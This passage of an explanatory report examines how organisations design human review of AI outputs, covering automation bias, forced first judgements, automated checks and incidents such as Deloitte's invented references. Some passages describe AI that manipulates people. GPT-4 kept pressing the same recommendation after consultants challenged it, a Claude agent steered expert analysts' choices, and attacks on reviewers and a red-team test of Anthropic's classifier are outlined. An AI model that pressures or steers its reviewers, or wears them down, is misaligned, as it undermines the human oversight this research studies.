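The claims office therefore can't assume that reviewers will catch 90% of errors just because it gives them the riskiest drafts. If they caught only 54% of the errors in the 300 riskiest drafts, they would stop about 16 a day instead of 26. Reviewers may also relax when they learn that a system has already screened the drafts, so the office should tell them why it picked each one.

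### Fewer and larger decisions

Claude Code users' readiness to reject plans suggests that organisations could also focus reviewers' attention on plans. A plan covers many later actions and describes them in terms of what the user wants, while even a developer may struggle to interpret a single command. People also reject sound plans when they change their minds or want something different, so the 39% doesn't measure how often they catch bad plans. But it does show that the same users who approve commands with little scrutiny will challenge a decision they understand and care about.

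*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that the major agent platforms now let users review a plan before work starts, change a proposed action or redirect the agent partway through, instead of only approving or rejecting actions. It also cites Anthropic's finding that experienced users approve more actions automatically but interrupt the agent more often.

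*(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (Zhu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) tested a process with only three human decisions per project. An AI system carried out social science studies on four datasets, from choosing a question to writing the paper. A person had to approve the research question, then the strategy for separating cause from correlation, and finally publication. The person made the first two decisions before seeing the results, so an appealing finding could not sway those decisions.

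The researchers compared 100 runs of this system with 100 runs of a version that used the same language model without human gates. Three experts, who did not know which version had produced each run, judged the output. Without the gates, 72% of runs had at least one critical failure, such as an invented reference or a conclusion that the data did not support, compared with 16% of runs with the gates.

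The gates account for only part of the improvement. The gated version also used fixed code to prepare the data and run the statistics, while in the other version the language model wrote that code itself. A smaller experiment separated the effects of the gates and the fixed code, with 20 runs of each combination.

| | Failures with human gates | Failures without human gates |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed code for data and statistics | 4 of 20 | 7 of 20 |
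| Code written by the language model | 9 of 20 | 14 of 20 |

Both changes appear to help, but differences of three and five runs out of 20 could easily be chance.

The scoring also favoured the gates. If a person refused to publish a flawed study, the run counted as a success, and the version without gates had no way to refuse. This probably explains how 35% of the gated runs could fall short on causal reasoning when only 16% counted as failures. Without gates, 69% fell short on that criterion, so the improvement is still large, but smaller than the headline result. Stopping a bad report is a success for an organisation, but it has to count the work it lost as well as the errors it avoided.

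Zhu and colleagues did not record how long people spent at each gate or whether different people would have made the same decisions. Making three decisions in a whole research project is also much less work than reviewing 30 claim files a day. The design is most useful where one early choice determines much of what follows, such as when a claims office approves the rule that its AI system will apply to a new type of policy.

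### When a person's changes lower the quality

Reviewers can also raise false alarms, wrongly rejecting or changing a correct output. Suppose the claims reviewers do this to 5% of the correct drafts they check. In 300 random drafts, they would stop about 11 errors and spoil about 14 correct decisions. In the 300 riskiest drafts, they would stop 26 errors and still spoil about 14 correct decisions.

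This risk grows as AI systems come to outperform the people who check them. In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2025) randomly assigned over 500 consultants, data analysts and managers to work without AI or with one of 13 language models of very different strength. Experienced professionals graded the results out of 7. For analysis and writing tasks, Merali also had the models' unaided answers graded.

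People working alone averaged 3.52, and those with an AI model averaged 4.34. The models' own answers improved by about half a point for each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train them, and the best scored above 6. But people using those models scored about 4.35 whether the model was weak or strong. They improved on the answers of the weakest models, but with the strongest they handed in worse work than the model would have produced alone.

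Merali concludes that people lower strong output towards their own level. Another explanation is that the participants never obtained strong output. They were doing a task with a chatbot's help, not reviewing a finished draft, and someone who pastes in only half the instructions will get a poorer answer than the model would give with all of them. Lack of incentive explains the result less convincingly, because the average grade was below 5 even though a grade of 5 or more doubled participants' pay.

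The result may not hold for other kinds of work either. In an earlier trial with 300 professional translators, Merali (2024) found that grades did rise with more powerful models, by 0.18 standard deviations for each tenfold increase in computing power. Translators may find it easier to recognise a good sentence and leave it alone.

A review step can guard against this by asking reviewers to look for specified errors and give a reason for each change. An instruction such as "Improve this draft" invites people to rewrite whatever they would have worded differently. Organisations evaluating the step should also compare the final versions with the unedited AI drafts, because the number of edits does not measure whether the drafts improved.

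### The case for automating routine approvals

Amazon has argued against routine human approval. In June 2026 Eric Brandwine, a vice-president at Amazon Security, said of people who repeatedly approve agents' actions that "pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job". According to The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing*, he compared them to nurses who stop responding to alarms after weeks of false ones. This is called "normalisation of deviance", in which people take a shortcut, nothing bad happens, and the shortcut becomes the normal way to work.

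Under Amazon's alternative, "accountability end to end", whoever deploys an agent remains responsible for what it does, even without approving each step. Every agent has its own identity, so the logs show that it acted on behalf of a named person. Automated limits do the routine checking. Some ban destructive actions, some cap each agent's permissions, and others narrow those permissions to the current task.

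Automated checks also do not tire, and engineers can improve and retest them quickly. In a two-week project, the safety company Apollo Research attacked Anthropic's classifier, Anthropic strengthened it, and the share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%. Attackers can exploit human approval. The Singapore Consensus report cites work in which Google DeepMind anticipates attacks designed to wear reviewers down or show them harmless-looking summaries.

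Amazon has an interest in this argument. Hembree (2026) points out in *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing* that the company sells services for running AI agents, and that customers can run many more of them if nobody has to approve each action. Yet Amazon itself added reviews by senior engineers after incidents tied to AI-assisted changes, according to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*. Its argument and its practice are compatible if senior engineers review consequential changes and leave routine actions to automated limits.

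### What automated checks can miss

If similar models do the work and check it, they may share blind spots. The classifier in Claude Code is a Claude model. Anthropic hides the agent's explanations from it so that they cannot sway its decision towards approval, but this does not help when both models misinterpret the situation in the same way. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, it might treat "clean up the PR", a request to tidy a proposed code change, as permission to overwrite the project's history, whereas the developer who wrote the request knows what they meant.

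In one study from Zhu and colleagues' experiment, a standard statistical test showed that the comparison groups had already been diverging before the policy under study took effect, which undermined the study's conclusion. The AI reviewers at first played this down and suggested repairs. Later rounds of review treated it as serious, and the person with final approval refused to publish the study. The test, a fixed calculation, had exposed the flaw before any model or person judged it. Organisations do better to combine different kinds of checks than to add a second AI reviewer much like the first.

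Accountability is harder to preserve than Amazon's phrase suggests. Holding the owner of a thousand unattended agents responsible for an error may often fail Sterz and colleagues' test of fair blame. Good records would help, but *From Delegation to Action Approval* reports that only 20% of developers logged or audited what their agents did. Routine approval can also blur responsibility. IBM has warned that keeping a human in the loop can amount to "liability laundering", in which the person who gave approval takes the blame for a system that others designed.

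Automation could also leave an organisation with nobody who understands the work. If claims staff never read ordinary drafts, they may not notice when the system starts to misapply a clause, and they will struggle to explain a decision to a claimant who appeals. But approving every draft does not guarantee that staff understand the work. *From Delegation to Action Approval* proposes, as a hypothesis for later research, that the demands of supervision themselves lead developers to approve code they do not fully understand.

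On this evidence, automated checks should replace human approval for frequent, reversible actions that do little harm. People should keep the decisions that are hard to reverse and those where they have information the checker lacks, such as what they meant by an instruction. The random sample of low-risk drafts also becomes more important, because those may be the only low-risk drafts anyone reads.

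### When no amount of review is enough

Some tools are too unreliable for any of these arrangements. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) surveyed 41 policies that called for people to oversee government algorithms, and argues that most of the evidence shows people cannot provide the oversight these policies call for. Police in London, for instance, judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were. Judges in several parts of the United States often overrode risk scores, but typically to detain defendants the algorithm had recommended releasing.

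Green argues that requiring people to oversee an algorithm they cannot correct does harm. The requirement reassures the public and lets an agency adopt a tool it could not otherwise justify. It also moves the blame from the leaders who chose the tool to the frontline staff who use it. When policymakers trust an algorithm so little that they want staff to override it often, they should improve it or stop using it.

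Green finds the same difficulty in the Wisconsin Supreme Court's 2016 ruling on COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. The court allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores but not to let them determine the sentence. It upheld the sentence under appeal because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. But a score can improve sentencing only if it changes some sentences, so there is no reason to use one that may only support a decision the judge would have reached anyway.

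Green proposes that before an agency uses an algorithm, it should justify in writing why the algorithm suits the decision at all, with evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public would then have to review and approve that justification. This would be slow, and a private company has no obvious equivalent to public approval. But the first step is useful to any organisation, because it requires evidence about the reviewers before the organisation relies on them.

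The argument is strongest for predictions, since a judge cannot look up whether a defendant will offend again. It is weaker for drafts whose errors a competent person can find in the file, but it applies fully to a draft that depends on whether a claimant is telling the truth.

A claims office can act on this by adding a risk tier for cases where the AI system does not draft the letter. Suppose the system gets 20% of claims involving disputed credibility wrong, and reviewers, even with unlimited time, catch half of those errors, so 10% of the letters are still wrong. If staff working without the AI get only 5% wrong, the office should give those claims back to them.

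## Decide what reviewers see and in what order

A reviewer who has the full 12 minutes for a claim can still use them badly. If the AI's refusal letter fills the screen when the file opens, the reviewer reads the medical report knowing which conclusion the report is meant to support. The claims office could hold the letter back until the reviewer has reached a view, or show only a recommendation or a warning flag. It could also add explanations, confidence scores and source documents. Researchers have tested several of these choices, and some that sound protective have helped less than their designers hoped.

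### The pull of an answer already on the screen

Hospitals gave mammogram readers computer advice long before language models existed. *Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions*, a study of how physicians work with AI, cites research from 2004 in which experienced physicians failed to overrule wrong advice in 33% to 48% of cases.

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch and colleagues, 2023) reports the experiment with 27 radiologists that the EDPS cites. The radiologists rated how suspicious each image looked, next to a suggestion that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced gave the right rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced gave the right rating 82% and 46% of the time. Experience gave considerable protection, but a wrong suggestion still left even the most experienced wrong more than half the time.

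*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026, PNAS Nexus) tested whether reviewers push back harder when they are told that a machine produced the answer. In the experiment, 1,339 Greek teachers each saw a pupil's exercise that already had a mark of 5 out of 10, and gave their own mark. The researchers told each teacher, at random, that either a colleague or an AI system had given the 5. Half of the teachers saw an exercise with four of the five answers right, which deserved an 8, so the 5 was too harsh. The others saw an exercise with only one right answer, which deserved a 2, so the 5 was too lenient. A list showed which answers were correct, so anyone could work out the fair mark by counting.

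When the mark of 5 was too harsh, the teachers' own marks were an average of 1.4 points from the fair mark if they thought a colleague had given the 5, and 1.6 points if they thought an AI had. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, the AI label increased this distance by 0.3 points, or 22%. When the 5 was too lenient, the label made no significant difference. These teachers were rather unwilling to let AI grade at all, so reviewers who say they are sceptical of AI may still fail to correct its mistakes.

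This result should worry a claims office, because a wrongly refused claim resembles the harsh mark. But hiding the AI label would solve only a small part of the problem. Under either label, teachers left about half of a three-point error in place, and they left even more when the mark was too lenient. Every group saw a proposed mark, so the results don't show how much that mark influenced teachers and how much they were using their ordinary discretion. The experiment was also a survey about one exercise, and no real pupil was affected.

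### Own judgement first, AI second

Cognitive forcing means designing a task so that people have to think before they can accept an AI's answer. Usually they must commit to their own answer before they see the AI's.

Much of the hope for this method comes from *To Trust or to Think* by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021). They asked 199 people to make meals healthier by replacing an ingredient, with help from an AI that was sometimes wrong. Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation straight away. Others had to decide first, wait for the suggestion or ask for it. People relied less on wrong suggestions with these three designs than when they saw the suggestion and explanation straight away. But the designs that reduced this reliance most got the worst ratings, and people who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more.

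Neely (2026), in *A human in the loop is not a control*, describes a less encouraging randomised medical trial, published in npj Digital Medicine in November. An AI system helped 48 physicians classify heart sounds while the researchers lowered its reliability from 90% to 60%, then 50%, then 0%. The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%. Only six physicians (12.5%) volunteered that the system had got worse, and only 18 said so when asked directly.

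One group of physicians had to form a view before seeing the AI's answer, but this did not improve their performance. In the last block, every AI answer was wrong, so physicians could be right only by contradicting it. The group that formed a view first was right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for the group that saw the AI's answer first. Both results are far better than blind approval would have produced, but poor given that the AI was always wrong. With only 48 participants, the 13-point difference could be partly chance, so it is safer to conclude that requiring a view first did not help than that it did harm.

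Several things could explain why the two experiments disagree. Buçinca and colleagues looked at whether people relied on wrong suggestions, while the heart-sound trial measured whether the final answer was right, and someone can ignore the AI and still be wrong. The quality of the first judgement probably matters too. In the last block of the heart-sound trial, the researchers deliberately mismatched what the physicians heard with what they saw, so a first judgement may have been little better than a guess. More than a third of the physicians were also still in training. Finally, the AI had started out reliable, and each time a physician commits to an answer and then sees the AI agree, they have another reason to trust it.

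People can still give up a view after committing to it. The pathologists in Rosbach and colleagues' study made their own estimate first, but sometimes dropped a correct one for wrong advice. Showing the AI's assessment first made no systematic difference to loan specialists in Dreyfuss and Hoong's experiment (*Calibrated Coarsening*, 2025), but this is a weak test because the experiment did so in only a tenth of cases.

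At the claims office, forcing adds little time to a full check, because the 12 minutes already include reaching a conclusion before comparing it with the draft. If recording that conclusion takes 30 seconds, the ten reviewers can check 288 drafts a day instead of 300. When reviewers spend only 3 minutes on a draft, forcing only makes them record a guess.

The recorded conclusions also show how often reviewers changed their minds after seeing the draft, and a later audit of those files can show whether the changes were for the better. An office that shows the draft first has no such record, so it can't tell whether a reviewer agreed with the AI or never had a view.

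### A finished draft, a recommendation or a flag

A finished draft saves the most work, but it gives the reviewer a conclusion and the reasons for it, already written out. A bare recommendation, such as "refuse", leaves the reviewer to supply the reasons. A flag points to something that needs attention, such as a missing medical report, and leaves the whole decision to the reviewer.

When a system flags suspicious items, reviewers may assume that anything unflagged is safe. Computer-aided detection for mammograms works largely by marking suspicious areas. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes a study of 50 professional readers in which the six most skilled became significantly worse at detecting difficult cancers when they used such a tool. Six readers is a small sample, but the result suggests that even modest help can harm experts' performance.

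The office can also have the reviewer read the file and decide before the AI system writes a letter to match the decision. Suppose, again with invented figures, that writing a letter by hand takes 10 minutes and checking the AI system's letter takes 2.

| What the AI provides | Minutes per claim | Claims per day for ten reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| A finished draft, which the reviewer checks fully | 12 | 300 |
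| A recommendation or flag, after which the reviewer decides and writes the letter | 22 | about 164 |
| A letter written after the reviewer has decided | 14 | about 257 |

The last arrangement keeps most of the time saved, because the AI still drafts the letter. It suits claims where the reviewer has to weigh evidence. It also means the reviewer no longer chooses between a finished refusal that needs one click and an approval they would have to write from scratch. The reviewer still has to check that the letter gives their actual reasons, because a language model can produce plausible reasons for either decision.

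### A yes or no instead of a score

Many systems show a score, such as a 63% probability that a borrower will repay. Dreyfuss and Hoong tested whether people decide better when they see less detail. Their method, calibrated coarsening, replaces the full range of scores with a few categories, divided at carefully chosen points.

The simplest version has two categories. Let *p* be the AI's estimate of the probability that a loan will be repaid. A lender that gains *b* from a repaid loan and loses *c* on a bad one should approve when *p* × *b* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *c*, or when *p* is above *c*/(*b* + *c*). If the gain and the loss are equal, the cut-off is 50%. If a bad loan costs three times as much as a good one earns, it is 75%. Dreyfuss and Hoong show mathematically that this cut-off is close to the best place to divide the scores under two conditions. Small shifts in the cut-off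 must change few people's willingness to follow the advice, and the people who follow it must see much the same kinds of cases as everyone else.

Withholding details from reviewers can help because people combine information badly. Suppose an AI gives a loan applicant a score of 60%, and the specialist has doubts because of the applicant's income and credit history. The specialist may see 60% as lukewarm and refuse the loan. But the score already reflects those facts, so the specialist is counting them twice. If the specialist sees only that the score is "above 50", it could be 60% or 95%. That is a stronger reason to approve than a score of 60%, and some doubtful specialists will change their minds.

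In the experiment, 149 loan specialists each judged 50 real applications whose outcomes the researchers knew, ten under each of five conditions.

| What the specialists saw with the application | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| No AI assessment | 68% |
| The AI's score from 0 to 100 | 70% |
| Whether the score was above 30 | 69% |
| Whether the score was above 50 | 74% |
| Whether the score was above 70 | 67% |

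The theory had predicted the cut-off at 50, and the researchers had registered that prediction in advance. With this cut-off, specialists took about 43 seconds per application, 7% less than with the full score. The other cut-offs did no better than giving people no AI help, so an organisation can't expect an improvement just from replacing its scores with traffic-light colours.

The AI alone was right in 82% of cases, which was better than even the best arrangement. The specialists had no information that the AI lacked. Under those conditions, any display that makes people follow the AI more will improve their decisions. But a review step exists to catch the AI's errors, and a more persuasive signal could do harm there. The method suits routine predictions where the organisation has measured the AI's performance and found it better than its staff's. The experiment does not support using it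 for claims where a reviewer may know or find something that the system missed.

Results also differ for online fact-checking with AI predictions, which Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) studied in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*. According to Dreyfuss and Hoong, an earlier version of the paper found no benefit from coarser signals. The fact-checkers gave the AI's predictions too little weight, mostly because they were overconfident in their own judgement. They also put in less effort when the AI was confident.

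That drop in effort is the main argument against showing confidence scores during a review. A reviewer who checks less carefully when the score is high will also check less carefully when the AI is confidently wrong, as in Yan's simulation. An office that wants to show the score could wait until the reviewer has recorded a conclusion. If the AI disagrees with high confidence, the reviewer then has a reason to look again.

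### Explanations that discourage useful overrides

Explanations seem like a safeguard, because a reviewer who knows the AI's reasons can look for flaws in them. In *The Narrative AI Advantage*, Lane and colleagues (2025) asked 72 experts and 156 other people to screen proposals for innovations. Some screeners had no AI help, some saw only a recommendation, and some saw a recommendation with written reasons, according to Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*.

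The 2025 summary was favourable to explanations. Mouse movements suggested that screeners who engaged more deeply with the AI's advice to reject a proposal on objective grounds overrode that advice more often, especially when the AI gave reasons. iStart's *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, a later account of what appears to be the same experiment, reports nearly the opposite finding, that written reasons suppressed "productive overrides", in which a person correctly rejects bad advice.

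These findings are compatible if explanations led some people to override more often without making those overrides more accurate.

Explanations also take time to read. Most people need about a minute to read 200 words, which is a third of the time available for a hurried check. That minute is worthwhile if the explanation directs the reviewer to a particular passage, such as the clause that excludes flood damage, but probably wasted if it only restates the conclusion.

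A short warning that the AI can be wrong takes almost no effort to add. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026), 93% of people who received a warning said afterwards that they had noticed errors, compared with 82% of people who received none. But the two groups' estimates of how often the AI was wrong did not differ significantly, and noticing that a system makes mistakes is easier than finding the mistake in a particular file.

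### When the reviewer questions the AI

A reviewer who doubts a draft can often ask the system to defend it. *GenAI as a Power Persuader* (Randazzo and colleagues, 2025) studied management consultants using GPT-4, a 2023 language model, to work on a business problem. When the consultants checked its facts, pointed out inconsistencies or disagreed with its conclusions, GPT-4 often responded with more persuasion, such as extra data, a longer argument or an apology followed by the same recommendation. The paper calls this "persuasion bombing".

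Newer models may behave differently, and a model should defend a correct answer. But a reviewer sees much the same confident reply whether the answer is right or wrong. Each challenge also takes time and gives the reviewer more AI text to read, so a reviewer who meant to check the file may spend the 12 minutes discussing it with the AI instead.

Experts can also adopt an AI system's view without any dispute. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes a trial with 50 professional analysts, reported in full in *Who’s Aligned to Whom?* by Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin. The analysts used Claude Code to evaluate an advice programme for a fictional farming cooperative, then recommended either expanding or ending the programme. The evaluation involved four choices, each with two defensible answers. Turner's *AI advice and expert judgment* (2026) lists all four, including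 whether to measure crop yield per hectare or per unit of cost. For each choice, a coin flip secretly decided which answer the agent would favour. The agent had instructions to argue honestly and to give way if the data clearly supported the other answer.

A coin flip decided which option the agent favoured, and the analysts chose that option 86% of the time, when chance alone would give 50%. When analysts had already taken a side and the agent disagreed, they switched in 60% of cases, according to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German report on the study. When asked to justify their choices, 77% of the analysts repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word. Only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer, and more than half considered the final recommendation more their own than the agent's.

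The coin flip's direct effect on the final recommendation was smaller and not statistically significant. But the agent's positions on the four earlier choices predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. So a reviewer who looks only at the last step could approve a conclusion that the agent had largely settled earlier.

The 86% does not measure mistakes, because both answers were reasonable each time. An analyst with no strong view who accepts an honest argument has done nothing wrong. The agent also improved the work. According to *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, 55% of analyses done without AI had serious flaws, compared with 6% of those done with it, and the median time fell from 90 minutes to 65. The researchers had told the agent to take a side, and the analysts knew the methods but were new to the subject.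 But an agent given no instructions to favour anything still had preferences, and made the same five choices in 91% of runs. If many teams use the same model, their agreement may reflect the model's tendencies more than the evidence.

The trial does undermine the use of a signature or written justification as proof of independent judgement. Reviewers could fill in an approval screen's required comment box with the AI's arguments while sincerely believing those arguments to be their own. The Transmitter describes a similar result from a study without AI, in which estate agents' valuations followed manipulated asking prices, though the agents largely denied being influenced by them.

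Anthropic's researchers suggest that agents should present the best case for each option, or ask for the user's view first. Presenting both cases addresses the cause most directly, because the agent in the trial rarely explained why a competent analyst might choose the other option. In 39% of decisions, the analysts neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. Presenting both cases would roughly double the reading for each choice, so an office would have to keep it for the few choices that determine the result. The heart-sound trial suggests that asking for the user's view first would help little unless the user has good evidence to base it on.

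### Evidence that the AI did not select

A reviewer who sees only the draft and the passages it cites can check whether those passages support the conclusion, but not whether another document contradicts it. Suppose 18 of the claims office's 48 wrong drafts are wrong because the system overlooked a document, and the other 30 because it misread one it cited. Reviewers who catch 90% of the errors they can see would stop 27 of the 48 wrong drafts, or 56%, however much time they had. Asking the system for more supporting passages would not help, because the same system would choose what to show them.

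Dreyfuss and Hoong's model formalises this argument. If a reviewer's information adds nothing to the AI's assessment, the best decision depends on that assessment alone, and using the reviewer's own impression can only make the decision worse. The reviewer may still notice faulty reasoning, but the model leaves this out because it assumes that the assessment is a sound summary of the AI's information. To contribute more than that, the reviewer needs facts that could show the AI is wrong.

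The claims office can supply these at modest cost. The screen can list every document in the file, taken directly from the filing system, and mark those the draft does not cite. A fixed rule, with no language model involved, can check whether the file contains the documents required for that type of claim. The reviewer can search the original file, and can phone the claimant or the doctor when the papers leave a question unanswered. Citations still save time because they take the reviewer straight to the passage the draft relies on, but the reviewer should open the whole document and read the surrounding text.

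This reading takes most of the 12 minutes, so it is the first thing an office will want to shorten. Having the same AI system summarise the file would save considerable time, but if the system overlooked the medical report when it drafted the letter, it may well leave the report out of the summary too.

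## Name who checks and let them reject

A reviewer with enough time and the whole file may still skip the check if they think a colleague has done it or will. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility. When several people share a duty, each feels less bound to act on it. Organisations often respond to a mistake by adding another signature, which can make the problem worse. A reviewer who finds an error also needs a practical way to reject the output.

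### Why an extra signature can reduce checking

Suppose the claims office has a team leader sign each letter after the reviewer. A full check takes 12 minutes and catches 90% of errors, and 4% of drafts are wrong, so a reviewer working alone prevents one wrong letter for about every five and a half hours of checking. If the reviewer expects the team leader to catch 90% of whatever gets through, the reviewer's own checking appears to prevent only one wrong letter every 56 hours, and a reviewer with a long queue will be tempted to skim. The team leader, who assumes that the reviewer has read the file, can make the same calculation and skim too.

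The usual argument for several sign-offs assumes that each person checks as carefully as they would alone. If three people each catch 60% of errors independently, only 6% get past all three (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4). But if each relaxes because of the others and catches only 20%, 51% get past (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8), which is more than the 40% that one person catching 60% would miss.

Fahn and Li, in an article published by the University of Hong Kong, describe the same reaction to automated checks. When people believe a system has already checked something, they see less point in careful checking and do less of it. Fahn and Li mention evidence from algorithm-assisted evaluation but give no figures, so the size of the effect in an ordinary office is uncertain. The risk is real enough that anyone adding a sign-off should ask what the new person will look at that nobody else does.

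### Deloitte Australia's invented references

Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025) has released its letters with the consultancy Deloitte about a report with invented references. The department had hired Deloitte in December 2024 to review the system behind the Targeted Compliance Framework, under which welfare recipients can lose payments for missing their obligations. The department published the report in July 2025. Chris Rudge, a health and welfare law researcher at Sydney University, then alerted the media to errors in it, according to Fortune (2025).

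On 22 August the department forwarded a journalist's list of problems to Deloitte and asked for an answer the same day. The report attributed two books to the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford, who confirmed that neither exists, and cited one of them on five pages. It also gave the wrong title for an article by Terry Carney and used it to support a point about modular software design, when Carney had argued against excessive conditions on welfare. According to Fortune, the report also contained a made-up quotation from a federal court judgment.

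Two checks could have prevented this. Deloitte had a policy on telling clients about its use of AI, and the department had agreed to AI tools for analysing computer code. But Deloitte staff also used AI to summarise a court case and to complete and format citations, and the firm acknowledged that it had not followed the policy. The department therefore had no particular reason to distrust the references.

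The other check was to look up the references before submitting the report. Nobody in the released letters names the person at Deloitte who should have done this. The department wrote that it had "expected the highest level of quality assurance", which suggests it was relying on Deloitte's checks. Looking up a book in a library catalogue takes a minute or two, so even 200 references would take one person about a day. Checking whether each source supports the text takes longer, as the Carney article shows.

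Responsibility became much more specific after the errors came to light. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations demanded a check of every reference and one person's "personal assurance" that Deloitte would verify the final report. Deloitte's chief risk officer then directed an independent review, which corrected the references and the summary of the court case. Deloitte maintained the corrections did not affect its findings or recommendations.

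According to the department, Deloitte staff apologised at once for what they called poorly transcribed citations, but did not attribute the errors to AI. Deloitte later acknowledged, in a letter to the finance department on 2 September, that AI tools had probably contributed. Six days after that letter, the employment department asked for the final instalment of A$97,587.11 back, and Deloitte agreed to a partial refund. In its letter about the corrected report, Deloitte said the methodology now recorded the AI use that the department had agreed to, but did not mention adding the use of AI on citations.

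### Two court orders that went around their review

Two US federal judges withdrew orders in July 2025 because of errors that staff had introduced with AI. Senator Charles Grassley, chair of the Senate Judiciary Committee, asked both to explain, and they replied in October through the courts' administrative office.

In New Jersey, an intern used ChatGPT for legal research on an opinion in a securities case. The judge, Neals (2025), wrote that the intern had told nobody, and that both his chambers and the intern's law school forbade using it. Staff entered the opinion in the court record on 30 June. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Scrutinizes Federal Judges’ Apparent AI Use in Drafting Error-Ridden Rulings* lists quotations in the opinion that did not appear in the cited decisions, and cases for which it reported the opposite outcome. Defence lawyers reported the mistakes on 22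 July, and Neals withdrew the opinion the next day.

In Mississippi, a law clerk used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help draft an order pausing a state law against diversity programmes in public schools. The order named parties who were not in the case, misquoted the state law and referred to four people who had no part in the proceedings. The state's lawyers pointed out these errors, and the judge, Henry Wingate, replaced the order three days after issuing it. He at first called the mistakes "clerical", but in a later letter Wingate (2025) attributed them to "a lapse in human oversight".

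Both judges described a careful process in which every draft was supposed to pass through several levels of review, including citation-checking software whose results law clerks verify. Both also wrote that staff had published an early draft that had not been through any of this. The opposing lawyers ended up checking the orders. Neither judge explained who had released the draft or why staff could publish an order before the review was complete.

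Wingate now requires a second law clerk to review each draft independently before it reaches the judge. Staff must also print every cited case from Westlaw, a legal database, and attach it to the final draft. Printing helps catch invented cases, since they can't be found to print, and lets the judge compare quotations with the originals. But most of the reported errors in the Mississippi order concerned the parties, the facts and the state law, which printed cases do not cover. The second clerk could catch those errors by opening the case record, as long as the first clerk does not check less because a second one will follow.

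Neals replaced a spoken ban on generative AI with a written one and strengthened the review process. A written rule is harder to misunderstand, but the intern had already ignored two bans. According to Bloomberg Government's *Judges’ AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts* (2025), other judges and law professors think courts have more to gain from embracing the technology. For a review step, the more practical objection is that a ban gives staff a reason to hide their use of AI.

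### When the next reader does not know that AI was used

Readers look for the mistakes they expect the author to make. In a colleague's memo, they might check for an outdated figure or a weak argument. Few would check that a cited book exists, because a person who gives a page number has usually seen the page. But a language model can supply an author, title and page number for a book that does not exist. Readers who know that AI completed the references can check those first, when otherwise they would probably concentrate on the argument.

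Staff may have social reasons to keep quiet about using AI. Anthropic (2025) had an AI system interview 1,250 professionals. Of the 1,000 from the general workforce, 69% mentioned the stigma of using AI at work. A fact-checker said, "I don't tell anyone my process". A salesperson had heard colleagues call people who send AI-written emails "too lazy" to write a personal note. Among 125 people in creative jobs, 70% mentioned trying to manage how their peers judged their AI use.

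These figures do not show how many people hide their AI use, since someone can mention stigma and still be open about using AI. Anthropic also recruited participants through crowdwork platforms and used an AI tool to count the themes. Still, a fact-checker who hides AI use is a particular concern because colleagues rely on that person's check.

Concealment also moves work onto the reader. Fahn and Li discuss "workslop", a term from a Harvard Business Review article for content that looks polished but has little substance. Since polish no longer signals effort, readers have to examine a memo's claims to know whether it is sound. If a sender saves an hour by generating a memo, each recipient may have to spend 20 minutes checking it. A recipient who believes a colleague wrote it with care may not check it at all.

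A note attached to the document can restore some of the missing information, but it should include more than the fact that AI was used. In the experiment with Greek teachers, participants corrected an overly harsh mark less when they thought an AI had given it. A more useful note would be "AI completed references 12 to 60, and nobody has opened them yet." If staff have to fill in the note for every document, including those written without AI, they don't single themselves out by filling it in.

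The US courts' interim guidance of July 2025 is weaker. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges’ Responses Owning Up to AI Use*, it recommends that users consider "whether the use of AI should be disclosed". That leaves the decision to the user, who may be embarrassed to disclose it. A general label would also mean little in a law office because, as Neals pointed out, common research tools now have AI built in.

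### Rejection that takes more work than acceptance

The UK Home Office uses a tool called IPIC (Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases) to recommend which cases officials should deal with and what action to consider. The campaign group Privacy International obtained documents about the tool after a year of freedom of information requests. The group's *Automating the hostile environment* reports that officials had to explain why they rejected a recommendation, but not why they accepted one. They also had longer to change a rejection than an acceptance.

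The Home Office gave a different account to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK regulator for data protection and freedom of information. According to the ICO's *Decision notice* (2024), the Home Office said it encouraged staff to reject unsuitable recommendations and set no targets for how many they accepted or rejected. Staff who accepted a recommendation still had to enter the action in the main casework system before it took effect. The Home Office also said that IPIC only helps to decide which case to progress next, and does not recommend granting or refusing an application.

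A fair comparison of accepting and rejecting has to count all the work that follows each choice, including the extra step after acceptance. If entering the action takes five minutes and explaining a rejection takes two, rejection may be easier overall. But the extra step can also spread responsibility. An official might accept a doubtful recommendation because someone else will check it before anything happens, and the person who enters the action might assume the official has already checked it. Lawyers quoted by Privacy International say that officials sometimes accept recommendations without recording any reasons. Neither side gives an override rate, so it is unclear how often officials reject IPIC's recommendations.

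It is reasonable to ask reviewers to explain each rejection, and their answers help developers find faults. But requiring explanations only for rejections causes trouble, especially when staff are short of time. If a claims reviewer has 3 minutes per draft and a rejection takes another 4 to explain, rejecting a doubtful draft puts the reviewer more than one draft behind.

### Polish clerks who almost never changed the result

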